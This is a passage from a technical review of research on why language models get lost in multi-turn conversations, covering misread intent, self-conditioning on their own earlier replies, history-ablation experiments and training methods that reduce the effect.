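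*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains the same results differently. It treats an early guess as a rational response to training, which rewards helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones. It argues that the trouble starts when the model misreads the user's reply. A user who answers a wrong guess with a bare fact may mean to correct it, but the model may take the reply as a sign that the guess was fine.

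They divide success into understanding the request and carrying it out:

P(reply | context) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | context)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. Suppose a model understands two-thirds of its tasks, solves 90% of those, and never solves any of the rest by luck. It will solve 60% overall, although its ability to do the tasks hasn't changed.

The formula assumes that the reply is independent of the earlier conversation once the intent is known, but this independence is the point in dispute. If the assumption held, a model that understood the request perfectly could not be misled by its own old answers. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on wrong drafts are evidence against it, because the problem was fully stated and the drafts still did harm.

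Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because users leave out information that even the most capable model couldn't recover. That is surely true of some real conversations, but it doesn't explain the split-instruction results. In those tests, the user had supplied every fact by the end, and the same facts were nearly always enough when given in one message. To show that size makes no difference, they cite a relative loss of about 60% in models of all sizes, but in the original results models kept roughly 60% of their performance.

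Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and rewrites the user's request as one complete instruction. It follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, such as not treating a user's silence about a solution as approval. They report that this substantially reduced the losses in models including GPT-5.2. But the assistant then works from the rewritten instruction instead of the conversation, so the improvement could come from the clearer request or from the removal of the assistant's old replies.

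To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs to vary the clarity of the request independently of whether the old replies are present. If the model fails only because it misreads the request, a final message that restates every fact should restore performance, even with the old replies still in view. If it fails only because of the old replies, removing them should restore performance, even with the facts still scattered over several messages.

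Laban and colleagues ran a version of the restatement test on four of their tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| The same, then a final message restating everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| All pieces in one message, no earlier conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |

The restatement recovered about half the loss, which fits the idea that models misread or overlook scattered information. But both models still scored 14 to 18 points lower than they did without the earlier conversation, even though the user's wishes were now just as clear. The old replies are the most obvious explanation, but the extra length could also have contributed.

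Removing the old replies doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a neutral acknowledgement in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, and the average gain across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, was 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for conversations in which users replaced or withdrew parts of a request before the model carried it out. Giving the model the true final version of the request improved its performance, but it still did worse than when the request came in a single message. Misreading the request therefore seems to be part of the problem, but not all of it.

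### When the user corrects an earlier condition

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both new facts, which may be ambiguous, and explicit corrections, which shouldn't be. In one setting, the user adds pieces of the problem one at a time, as in the original experiment. In the other, the first message contains a complete problem with some wrong values, and the user then corrects them one by one. In the paper's example, a model suggests a ride-hailing service to a traveller in a hurry. When the traveller lowers the budget, the model keeps to ride-hailing and suggests spending time looking for someone to share the car, despite the traveller's hurry.

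Chen and colleagues call this contextual inertia and attribute most failures to it. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a problem the model could usually solve from a single message, and asked GPT-4o to classify the cause of each error. It attributed 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies, some of which were wrong and some of which were reasonable at the time but misleading later, like the three hours in the snowball problem.

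This is suggestive, but it has the same weakness as the estimates from failed agents. A judge who knows that the ending is wrong can easily find something earlier in the transcript to blame. When a user reveals a problem bit by bit, almost any early answer will look faulty afterwards.

GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally so for right and wrong answers. The researchers conclude that models follow their earlier reasoning regardless of its quality. That seems fair, but the result also means that resemblance alone doesn't predict failure, and keeping most of an earlier solution is sensible when most of it is right.

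Their training method therefore tries to weaken the habit only where it does harm. They select conversations in which the model does worse than it would if it had the full instruction in one message. The model writes several final replies to each, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. A reply earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 if not, plus a small bonus proportional to

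(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pₜ is the probability that the original, untrained model would give to the reply's t-th token after seeing only the full instruction and the reply so far. The bonus is an average of these probabilities. In the snowball problem, a reply that works out a net gain of 12 an hour is likely given the full instruction, so it would earn a high bonus. A reply that begins by adjusting "the three hours from before" would earn less, because the full instruction doesn't mention that figure.

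The researchers trained four small open models on split maths problems. The table shows the share of maths problems the models solved before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, and after training with the bonus.

| Model | Pieces added: before / ordinary / with bonus | Conditions corrected: before / ordinary / with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 / 63.6 / 71.5 | 60.3 / 73.4 / 74.5 |
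| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 / 80.3 / 85.7 | 66.9 / 83.6 / 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 / 83.9 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 88.2 / 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0 / 60.8 / 64.9 | 58.5 / 62.0 / 64.0 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary training. The bonus added another 4 to 8 points when the user supplied missing pieces, but made little difference when the user made corrections. Before training, all four models also did better with corrections than with added pieces. Explicit corrections may be easier to interpret, which would fit the intent-mismatch account. But in the correction setting the model also has the whole structure of the problem from the start and only has to change some numbers, and that alone may make the task easier.

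All four models also improved somewhat at coding, although they trained only on maths. After training, their final answers still closely resembled helpful earlier replies, and resembled harmful ones less. This supports the researchers' claim that the training weakened the habit selectively. But a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than it does with a single message, and these models were far smaller than the leading ones.

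Another approach is to train models to wait until they have enough information before answering. This worked about as well when users added pieces of the problem over time. It helps less when users later correct something they said, because the problem already looked complete when they asked for an answer.

The difficulty also extends beyond small models and school maths. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found substantial losses across several model families when users revealed, revised or redirected their requests.

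### A misreading that rules out the right answer

Misreading and self-conditioning can also work together, with a misreading starting an error and the stored result keeping it going. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes how that can happen. In its model, the user wants one item, X, from a finite list of candidates. Each exchange implies a condition that X satisfies. The assistant applies its own version of that condition and removes every candidate that fails it. A misreading does lasting harm when the assistant's version excludes X.

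In one example, an assistant asks a traveller what departure time would suit, and the traveller says not before 6 p.m. The assistant records this as before 6 p.m., which removes the right flight from the list. Later answers about price or luggage can't restore it, because each new condition only removes more flights. The assistant will eventually propose a wrong flight. When the traveller refuses it, the assistant can tell that something went wrong but not which condition caused the error.

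The Loci system estimates which recorded conditions are likely to be wrong. For each remaining candidate, it identifies the conditions that would have to be wrong if that candidate were the target. It weights the candidates by how well they fit the rest of the conversation. Then, for each condition, it adds up the weights of the candidates that would require that condition to be wrong.

Suppose the assistant has recorded three conditions for a flight (before 6 p.m., direct, under £200) and exactly one is wrong. Of the flights that break only one condition, six leave too late, two have a stopover and two cost too much. If all ten are equally plausible, there is a 6 in 10 chance that the time condition is wrong. Loci leaves the condition alone, asks the user to confirm it or deletes it without asking, depending on how high this probability is.

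In the tests, Llama 3.1 8B played games in which it asked questions to identify an animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, it needed about 8 more interactions on average with Loci, about 20 when it checked its conditions from the latest backwards, and 42 when it started over. Within each category, Loci needed 46–79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. It also did better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to pick out its own misreadings. GPT-4 could usually reject its own false claims in a fresh session, but finding the faulty step in a long exchange is harder, and the misunderstanding that caused the error may also distort the model's search for it.

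These results show that finding the faulty condition helps, but not how persistently a model would rely on it without intervention. The researchers used each exchange to filter the list, so an excluded target stayed excluded by design. The method also assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout. If the traveller has changed her mind, her refusal doesn't mean that the assistant misread her.

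Laban and colleagues advise users to open a new conversation when a model gets lost, but they suggest first asking the model to gather everything the user has told it, then taking that summary along. The restart in the Loci experiments threw away everything except the rejected guess, so its serious drawbacks need not contradict their advice. A summary written by the model could still carry the misreading into the new conversation. A traveller can avoid this by copying her own words ("not before 6 p.m.") instead.

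## What happens when the assistant's earlier turns are removed or replaced

Starting a new conversation removes both the assistant's old replies and everything the user said. Researchers can isolate the effect of the replies by deleting or rewriting only the assistant's turns. If the model then does better, something in its replies was misleading it, and if it does worse, the replies contained something it needed.

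### Real conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on 350 logged conversations between people and chat assistants, each 5 to 10 exchanges long, on subjects from coding to creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model) answered each user message from the second onwards, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history one, judging quality and whether the answers stayed on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

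The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, or better.

| History the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages only (assistant-omitted history) | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing before the current message | 0 | 0 |

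"About as well" here includes even cases where the full history clearly won, as long as the confidence intervals for the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart.

Summaries and the last exchange often matched the full history with about an eighth of the text. The assistant-omitted history, which replaced each reply with "[Response provided]", led to lower-quality answers. The next answer evidently often depended on something in the old replies, but one sentence about each reply was usually enough.

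Summaries also prevented some mistakes. In one coding conversation, the user asked for a small function to split up text for testing. With the full history, the model reused a long program from the first turn and never wrote the function. With summaries, it wrote the function.

How much a model loses without its old replies depends on what the user asks next. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for an example in Python instead of Java, and 33.1% referred back to earlier turns without giving concrete feedback ("Reflect on your response"). For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the old replies made little difference to new requests and helped most with follow-ups. The average effect of removing old replies across logged chats therefore depends partly on how often users make new requests.

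The judge could see the assistant's earlier replies, so it may also have favoured answers that fitted them. When GPT-5 saw only the user's messages, it often rated answers written without the earlier replies about as highly as those written with them.

### Whose replies were in the history

These comparisons don't directly measure self-conditioning, because other models wrote the logged replies. One collection came from GPT-4 models, and the other from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

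Huang and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which each model's own replies were added to its history. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when their replies were included. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better without them, although both had benefited from the logged replies. The DeepSeek result is fragile, because the full history had a slight advantage when the judge was given only the final answers, without the reasoning. Still, a model that benefits from another assistant's replies can apparently do worse with its own.

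The same researchers also tested the effect of models' own replies, using 103 of the split maths problems from Laban and colleagues' experiment. Omitting the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one problem, John has an 80-foot tree and can use 80% of it. He cuts that into 4-foot logs, gets 5 planks from each log, and sells each plank for $1.20. He gets 16 logs and 80 planks, which sell for $96 in total.

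When Qwen3-4B was given the tree's height, it invented a diameter of 10 inches and calculated a volume. It got the volume slightly wrong (44.2 cubic feet instead of 43.6), based each later step on the result, and ended up with 16.3 logs and $97.80. The invented diameter alone would not have affected the answer, because it cancels out when the usable volume is divided by the volume of one log. Without its earlier replies, the model answered $96.

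The maths comparison changed more than the replies, however. The histories without the assistant's replies were also shorter and came with an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message. That instruction could easily hurt performance on a problem whose facts are spread over several messages, so the experiment may understate the harm done by the old replies.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports larger losses on a set of 48 tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 89.6% of them without its earlier replies and on 68.8% with them. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.3%. When Mistral-7B could see its earlier replies, it still tended to treat the information as incomplete at the last turn, but it answered when they were removed. So a model can also persist in holding back an answer, which is a possible drawback of training models to wait for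 more information.

### Faults that carry over from one reply to the next

Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 answers from 150 of the logged conversations for visible faults carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%), which came from 59 of the conversations (39.3%).

| Type of fault | Answers | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | Keeps to the content or form of an earlier reply after the user has asked for something else |
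| Code carryover | 30 | Reuses faulty code, or the syntax of a language the user no longer wants |
| Factual carryover | 27 | Repeats a false claim as if it were true |
| Reasoning carryover | 6 | Repeats or expands a wordy pattern of reasoning |
| Formula carryover | 1 | Reuses a formula incorrectly |

(The types add up to 103, one short of the paper's total.)

In one conversation, GPT-5.2 invented the locations of some functions in a charting library. After the user pasted in the correct code, the model admitted the mistake and corrected the functions' names, but kept the invented locations. When its earlier replies were omitted, it got the locations right. In another conversation, Qwen3-4B listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among novels with child narrators, though adults narrate both, and began copying them into the abstract it wrote next.

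The 14.3% figure is rough because the judge had to decide from the transcript alone whether an earlier reply had caused each fault, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions by hand. A model may repeat a false claim because the claim was in its last reply, or because it learned the claim in training and would make it in a fresh conversation too. The paper also doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in these histories, so some of the faults may have started with another model.

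### The filler control

The length of the context could also contribute to these faults. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 96 answers with the three most common faults. They replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length, using Python snippets for the code faults and Wikipedia passages for the others, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge found no carried-over fault in any of the 96 new answers. The researchers conclude that the content of the old replies matters more than the length of the context.

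The design nearly guaranteed this result, because a fault can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The judge's instructions were to flag an answer only if the model's earlier responses had harmed it, so an ordinary mistake caused by a long context wouldn't count. If GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim it had learned in training, a judge looking at Wikipedia passages would have no earlier claim to match it with, though the paper doesn't state which version of the history the judge saw. The count could therefore fall to zero even if the new answers were no more accurate than the old ones.

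The second weakness is that the researchers regenerated only the flagged answers. Suppose 200 answers each have a 50% chance of containing a fault. About 100 will contain one. If the researchers regenerate those 100 with nothing changed, about 50 will no longer have a fault. About 50 of the other answers would gain one if they were regenerated too, but the researchers didn't regenerate them.

Chance alone probably didn't remove all 96 faults. If each had a 3% chance of recurring with the original history, the probability that none would recur is about 5%, assuming the answers are independent. But without a rerun on the unchanged history, we can't tell how many would have disappeared anyway. We also don't know how many new faults the filler would have caused in the other 633 answers.

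The filler also looked out of place in a conversation. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A model that recognises its supposed replies as garbage may disregard them, but it might not disregard a long, sensible history.

The researchers' conclusion may still be right. The individual examples are persuasive, especially where the model avoided the error once its old replies were gone, but the 96 out of 96 result adds little to them. A much better test would have scored all 729 answers for accuracy with the original history, with the filler, and in an unchanged rerun.

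### Replacing every reply with "Acknowledged"

Li and colleagues avoided most of these problems by scoring the final answer to a task. They used all six split-instruction tasks and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. After each conversation finished, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. They did this for 2,973 conversations, both successful and unsuccessful, so random differences between runs should largely cancel out in the average.

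The small average gain mentioned earlier (2.7 points out of 100) combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores for calling software tools rose by 22.3 points, while scores for writing Python functions fell by 13.3. Scores for database queries rose by 3.6 points, though the confidence interval includes zero, and scores for the other three tasks changed less. Four of the models improved on average, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points.

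The paper doesn't explain these differences. In coding, an earlier draft may often be worth building on. The placeholder itself might also hurt performance, because a model that appears to have answered every message with "Acknowledged" could continue that pattern instead of doing the task. The experiment would then be causing self-conditioning of its own.

On pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. The net gain is more reliable than the two separate counts, which overstate how many outcomes depended on the old replies because some would have changed on any rerun.

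To control for length, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. They chose 300 conversations for this test before seeing its results, and 264 were usable. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short placeholder and 6.8 with the long one. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from shortening the history.

This is considerably stronger evidence than the filler control, but it has limits. The confidence interval for the difference between the two placeholders runs from −3.9 to 3.5 points, so length could still have a modest effect. One word repeated hundreds of times is also easier to ignore than ordinary prose. Finally, the user's messages stayed the same, whereas a real user might have responded differently to different replies.

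### Changing one reply at a time

Replacing every reply helps some conversations and harms others, so Li and colleagues tested the effect of each reply separately. They chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than when it received the full instruction in one message. For each earlier reply, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite everything after it.

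In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these edits improved the result. In the average conversation, about 32% of the edits helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. How far the edited reply was from the end of the conversation made almost no difference, so deleting the oldest replies first would be a poor way to find the harmful ones.

These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of the edits. Li and colleagues chose conversations that had gone badly and gave each about six new attempts. If the model had a 10% chance of succeeding each time it retried an unedited conversation, six attempts would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. That is close to the 48.4% of conversations on the pass-or-fail tasks in which at least one edit turned failure into success. The researchers don't report any unedited reruns, so the true chance of success without an edit could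 be much lower than 10%.

They did test whether the edits gave repeatable results. They took 60 conversations, selected the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more. In 43 of the 60, all three runs agreed on whether the edit helped, harmed or changed nothing, so the outcomes clearly weren't arbitrary. But if a failed conversation would usually succeed on a second attempt anyway, even an irrelevant edit would consistently appear to help.

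### When earlier replies help

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is a set of long test conversations in Chinese. A user may mention in passing that the couch is covered in cat hair, then ask for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. A good answer must leave out lilies, which are toxic to cats. In other conversations, prices or budgets change repeatedly, or the assistant must wait for a formal condition to be met before it draws up a plan.

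Ye and colleagues gave 17 model configurations (some models appear twice, with and without thinking) three versions of the history. One included the model's own replies, one included replies by GPT-5.5, and one had only the user's messages. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| What the final answer requires | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a casual remark | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
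| Using the latest values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Waiting until a condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

For casual remarks, including GPT-5.5's replies raised scores by about 12 points compared with including no replies. Ye and colleagues explain that a strong reply can turn a passing remark about a cat into an explicit requirement, such as that any plant must be safe for pets. A later answer can then follow that requirement without having to work out again why the cat matters.

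This result is mainly evidence about GPT-5.5's replies, although the paper describes it as assistant replies helping models remember. Keeping the models' own replies raised scores by only 3 points on average, and eight of the 17 configurations scored higher without them. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 48.5 to 69.6 when its replies were removed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 35.0 to 16.6. Each score comes from a single run on about 35 tasks with one judge, so differences for individual models may be partly due to chance.

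The results are much more consistent for values that change. Removing the models' own replies raised the average by nearly 14 points. Fourteen of the 17 configurations improved, and the other three lost at most half a point. An old reply may contain a price that the user has since changed, or a plan based on the old price, and the model has to choose between its own figure and the user's.

GPT-5.5's replies did not cause this harm, although they also made the history longer. They are a more natural length control than Wikipedia passages or a repeated word because they fit the conversation. The control is inexact, since GPT-5.5's replies may have differed in length from the other models' own. But the result suggests that the harm came from what those models had written, rather than from a long history or the mere presence of assistant replies.

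When models had to wait for a condition before producing the plan, it made little difference which earlier replies they saw. They tended to produce the plan too early regardless, so their own earlier turns don't seem to be the main cause of that failure.

Together, the experiments suggest that a model's earlier replies help when they are sound and add something the user's messages don't state, such as a draft the user wants revised or a requirement the user only hinted at. They tend to do harm when they include guesses or outdated values and the user's messages already contain everything the model needs. Weaker models sometimes do better with another model's replies than with their own, perhaps because their own are worse.

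These situations are hard to tell apart in advance. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer an answer written with the full history, but its F1 score was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect. A compromise is to keep part of each reply. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested this on models that had to notice when a user's requirements contradicted each other. In most settings, keeping the beginning and end of each reply and cutting the middle worked at least as well as keeping everything or nothing. But the test was about users' contradictions rather than the assistant's mistakes, and a wrong figure at the end of a reply would stay in the history.

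## Why models continue their own earlier behaviour

In many of these experiments, a model built on its own wrong answer even though it could solve the same problem from a single message. The main explanation is that developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text by many people, some careful and some not. The text so far helps to show which kind of person is writing. If the first half of a page of sums contains three mistakes, the second half probably contains some too, and a good predictor will give them a higher probability. In a chat, mistakes in the model's own replies therefore make further mistakes more likely, even though nobody wants them.

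### The history as evidence about the author

The idea can be written as a formula:

P(next output | history) = Σ P(next output | author, history) × P(author | history)

The sum runs over every kind of author who might be writing. The first factor is the chance that this kind of author would produce this output next, and the second is how probable this kind of author is, given the text so far. The formula describes the probabilities a good predictor would give, even if it has no explicit notion of an author.

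Suppose every author is either careful, making a mistake on 1% of turns, or careless, making a mistake on 30%. Before any text appears, the author has a 95% chance of being careful, so the predicted error rate on the first turn is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30%, or 2.45%.

Every turn then shifts the odds. A mistake is 30 times as likely from the careless author, so it multiplies the odds of carelessness by 30. A correct turn multiplies them by 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.71. After ten turns, the predictions are as follows:

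| Mistakes in the first ten turns | Chance that the author is careless | Predicted chance of a mistake next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 29.8% |

One mistake has little effect in this example because about ten correct turns would cancel it, and the history has nine. A second mistake makes the less accurate author the more likely one. The predicted error rate then levels off near 30%, because neither author makes mistakes more often than that. In the running-sum experiment, accuracy kept falling as the share of wrong totals rose, which would fit a wide range of possible authors better than just two.

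A model that ignored the history would keep predicting 2.45% whatever happened. It would predict text less well, but its own mistakes couldn't mislead it. Better prediction can therefore make a model more susceptible to its earlier mistakes. A model must also somehow recognise that a total is wrong to treat it as evidence of carelessness, and stronger models are better at that. This would explain why larger models did not escape self-conditioning in the running sum.

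Developers then train the model further to act as a competent assistant, which should make a careless author seem much less likely from the start. In the example, even if the initial chance of a careless author falls from 5% to 0.1%, three mistakes in ten turns still raise the predicted error rate to 21%. The chance would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 to keep the rate below 2%. Training can also reward correct answers whatever the history contains, which may partly explain why thinking helped with the running sum.

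The account is plausible but hard to refute, because one can explain almost any effect of the history by imagining a suitable author. The most similar formal work is by Bigelow and colleagues (2026), who treat examples in the context as evidence that updates a model's belief about hidden concepts. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) applies that idea to a model's own earlier answers.

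### Exposure bias and an early study of code

An older explanation is exposure bias, a mismatch between how models are trained and how they are used. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token of an existing text, so its wrong guesses never become part of the text it continues. In use, the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. One mistake can lead to a context unlike anything in the training text, where the model is more likely to make another.

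Exposure bias attributes new mistakes to the context being unlike the model's training text, rather than to the model picking up on signs that the context is error-prone and continuing it accordingly, as in the prediction account. Only the prediction account clearly explains why new mistakes would be of the same type as the old ones. Exposure bias is now mainly of historical interest, since developers also train assistants on text that the models themselves have written. However, a similar mismatch between training and use could persist if that training seldom includes long conversations with mistakes.

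In an early study of code, *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that mistakes of the same type occur together. They had CodeGen models complete 100,000 unfinished functions from public Python projects, then checked the results with a program that detects errors without running the code. They counted only errors that were absent from the code the model had been given.

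The model with 2 billion parameters made an error of a given type 7.8 to 215 times as often when the earlier code already contained one of that type. When the earlier code contained an undefined name, 26.3% of completions added another. The ratio was largest for formatted strings with nothing to fill in, which otherwise appeared in only about 0.1% of completions. But for every type, at least 65% of the new errors appeared where the earlier code had none of that type.

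Ding and colleagues compared different files instead of inserting errors into the same file, so their result is only a correlation. A file with many formatted strings gives both the programmer and the model more chances to get one wrong. The models are also long out of date. The study doesn't measure self-conditioning, because people wrote the earlier code. The result still fits the prediction account, since a mistake is evidence about the author whether a person or a model made it.

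### Attention to matching positions

When a model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much information it takes from that token. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of copying in these weights as agents played games, shopped and found their way through mazes. When writing a new reply, the model gave unusually high weight to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. For the tenth token, for instance, it drew heavily on tokens within five places of the tenth token in the previous reply. As the conversation grew, the total weight on the model's earlier replies increased, while the weight on the user's messages stayed fairly stable.

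Wan and colleagues call the tendency to imitate earlier replies conversational inertia. They connect it with induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next. But the evidence from attention to earlier replies is only correlational, and they say explicitly that they haven't shown this attention causes bad performance. An agent's replies often share a fixed format, so tokens at the same position tend to serve the same function, which could also explain the attention. Attending to an earlier move can also help a model avoid repeating it.

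One of their experiments does change the history. They started an agent from the same place in a maze each time, with one of two sets of four earlier moves in its context. One set led efficiently to that place (left, left, up, up), while the other went back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent then had 60 moves to finish, and the researchers ran each version 64 times. The agent explored worse after the back-and-forth history, however they managed the context afterwards.

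When the researchers kept only the last six turns, the planted moves soon dropped out of view, yet only 3.1% of the runs with the bad history (2 of 64) succeeded. The agent's own moves had presumably replaced the planted ones. When the researchers instead let the history grow to 12 turns and then cut it to the latest one, 32.8% succeeded. The history clearly affected what the agent did next, but imitation may not be the only reason, because the efficient moves also let the agent see more of the maze.

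Their training method has the model choose two actions at the same point in a task, one with a long history in view and one with only about six recent turns. It then trains the model to prefer the second action, which requires no record of which action succeeded. The researchers collected 1,000 such pairs from each of eight environments.

Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history and from 68.9 to 72.5 with the periodic cuts. Llama 3.1 8B's score barely changed, going from 48.3 to 47.9 with the full history and from 59.2 to 59.8 with the cuts. In the trained model, attention to matching positions also fell by about 11%, as one would expect if the attention pattern did harm. But the training could have changed many other things too.

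### Masking and replacing the earlier replies

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used Qwen3-8B to study the split instructions from Laban and colleagues' experiment. They also measured the ratio between the model's attention to the user's facts and its attention to guesses in its own earlier replies. They treat this ratio as a description, not a causal explanation. The user supplies all the facts in this test, so the ratio can't separate a preference for relevant text from a preference for the user's text.

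Their other two tests change what the model can see. In one, they took 537 conversations in which the model had earlier given an unsupported answer, and compared the probability of that answer at the end with the probability of the correct one. The old wrong answer was at least as probable as the correct one in 324 of them. In those 324, masking the old guesses shifted the log ratio of the two probabilities towards the correct answer by an average of 0.861, or a factor of about 2.4 per token. In the other 213, where the correct answer was already more probable, masking made almost no difference (0.005).

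The groups differ partly because the researchers sorted the conversations by starting value, and low values tend to rise after any change while high ones tend to fall. But sorting can't explain why the average over all 537 conversations rose by about 0.52, so that rise is good evidence that the guesses themselves pulled the model towards the wrong answer.

In the other test, the researchers replaced each earlier reply with acknowledgements ("Received. Acknowledged. Noted."), cut to the same number of tokens as the reply. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with those it gave when it had the whole instruction in a single message. The replacement made the two sets of probabilities more similar. The number of turns, the length and the user's words were unchanged, so the content of the replies must have caused the difference. However, the test only measures similarity to the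 single-message predictions, which can also be wrong.

Their training method uses two copies of the same model. The student reads the split conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final answer. The teacher, which stays fixed, reads the whole instruction in one message and gives its own probabilities for each token of the student's answer. Training minimises the average over the answer of

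D(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the student gives high probability to something the teacher considers unlikely. Like the bonus in Chen and colleagues' method, this discourages answers that build on an old guess, but it compares the two sets of probabilities at every token. Because the student learns from its own answers, the method also addresses the mismatch behind exposure bias.

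The researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on maths, then tested it on all six split-instruction tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, on target answers to the same conversations.

| Task, over several turns | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 65.9 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Python functions | 33.2 | 39.3 | 49.4 |
| Tool calls | 58.0 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
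| Database queries | 54.3 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| Table captions | 23.8 | 23.7 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 13.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

The maths result is impressive because the method closed most of the gap between split problems and problems given in a single message, while the single-message score stayed at 90.2. Ordinary fine-tuning did just as well on tool calls and nearly as well on database queries, so much of the gain on those tasks probably comes from practice at answering after a split conversation rather than the method itself. Results also varied between models. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.5 to 53.5, while the smaller Qwen3-4B improved only from 55.2 to 56.9.

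A model trained to disregard its old guesses might also disregard old replies that it needs. Lin and colleagues tested this with maths problems that required a value from an earlier assistant message, and the trained model scored 82.5%, the same as on the original problems. This result is reassuring, but the test was narrow, since useful drafts and half-stated requirements are harder to recognise than a single number.

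### When an earlier answer pushes the next one away

A model's earlier answer can also make a similar answer less likely. Armstrong tested this with yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects such as foods, animals and activities. In one conversation, the user asks whether chess is a sport, the experimenter inserts "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and the user then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. Armstrong measured the difference as

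log-odds of "Yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after "No"

A positive value means the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. In 21 of the 22 open models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, the smallest Qwen3, the probability moved by 71 points.

The value was positive for 63–93% of the question pairs in the three models trained only to predict text. The share was lower in versions of the same models trained as assistants. In Mistral 7B, for instance, it fell from 93% to 48%. It was 19% in Llama 3.1 8B, which Armstrong tested only as an assistant. Some of the negative values are reasonable, because a person who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. The prediction account is consistent with this, since an answer is evidence of the author's opinions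 as well as habits, but we can't use it to predict which will matter more.

For each model, Armstrong also found a single direction in the internal activations that separated having answered "Yes" from having answered "No". Removing that direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. This is causal evidence, unlike the attention patterns. But in two Qwen3 models, removing the direction also reversed at least a quarter of the answers to questions asked alone, so it isn't only a record of the earlier answer.

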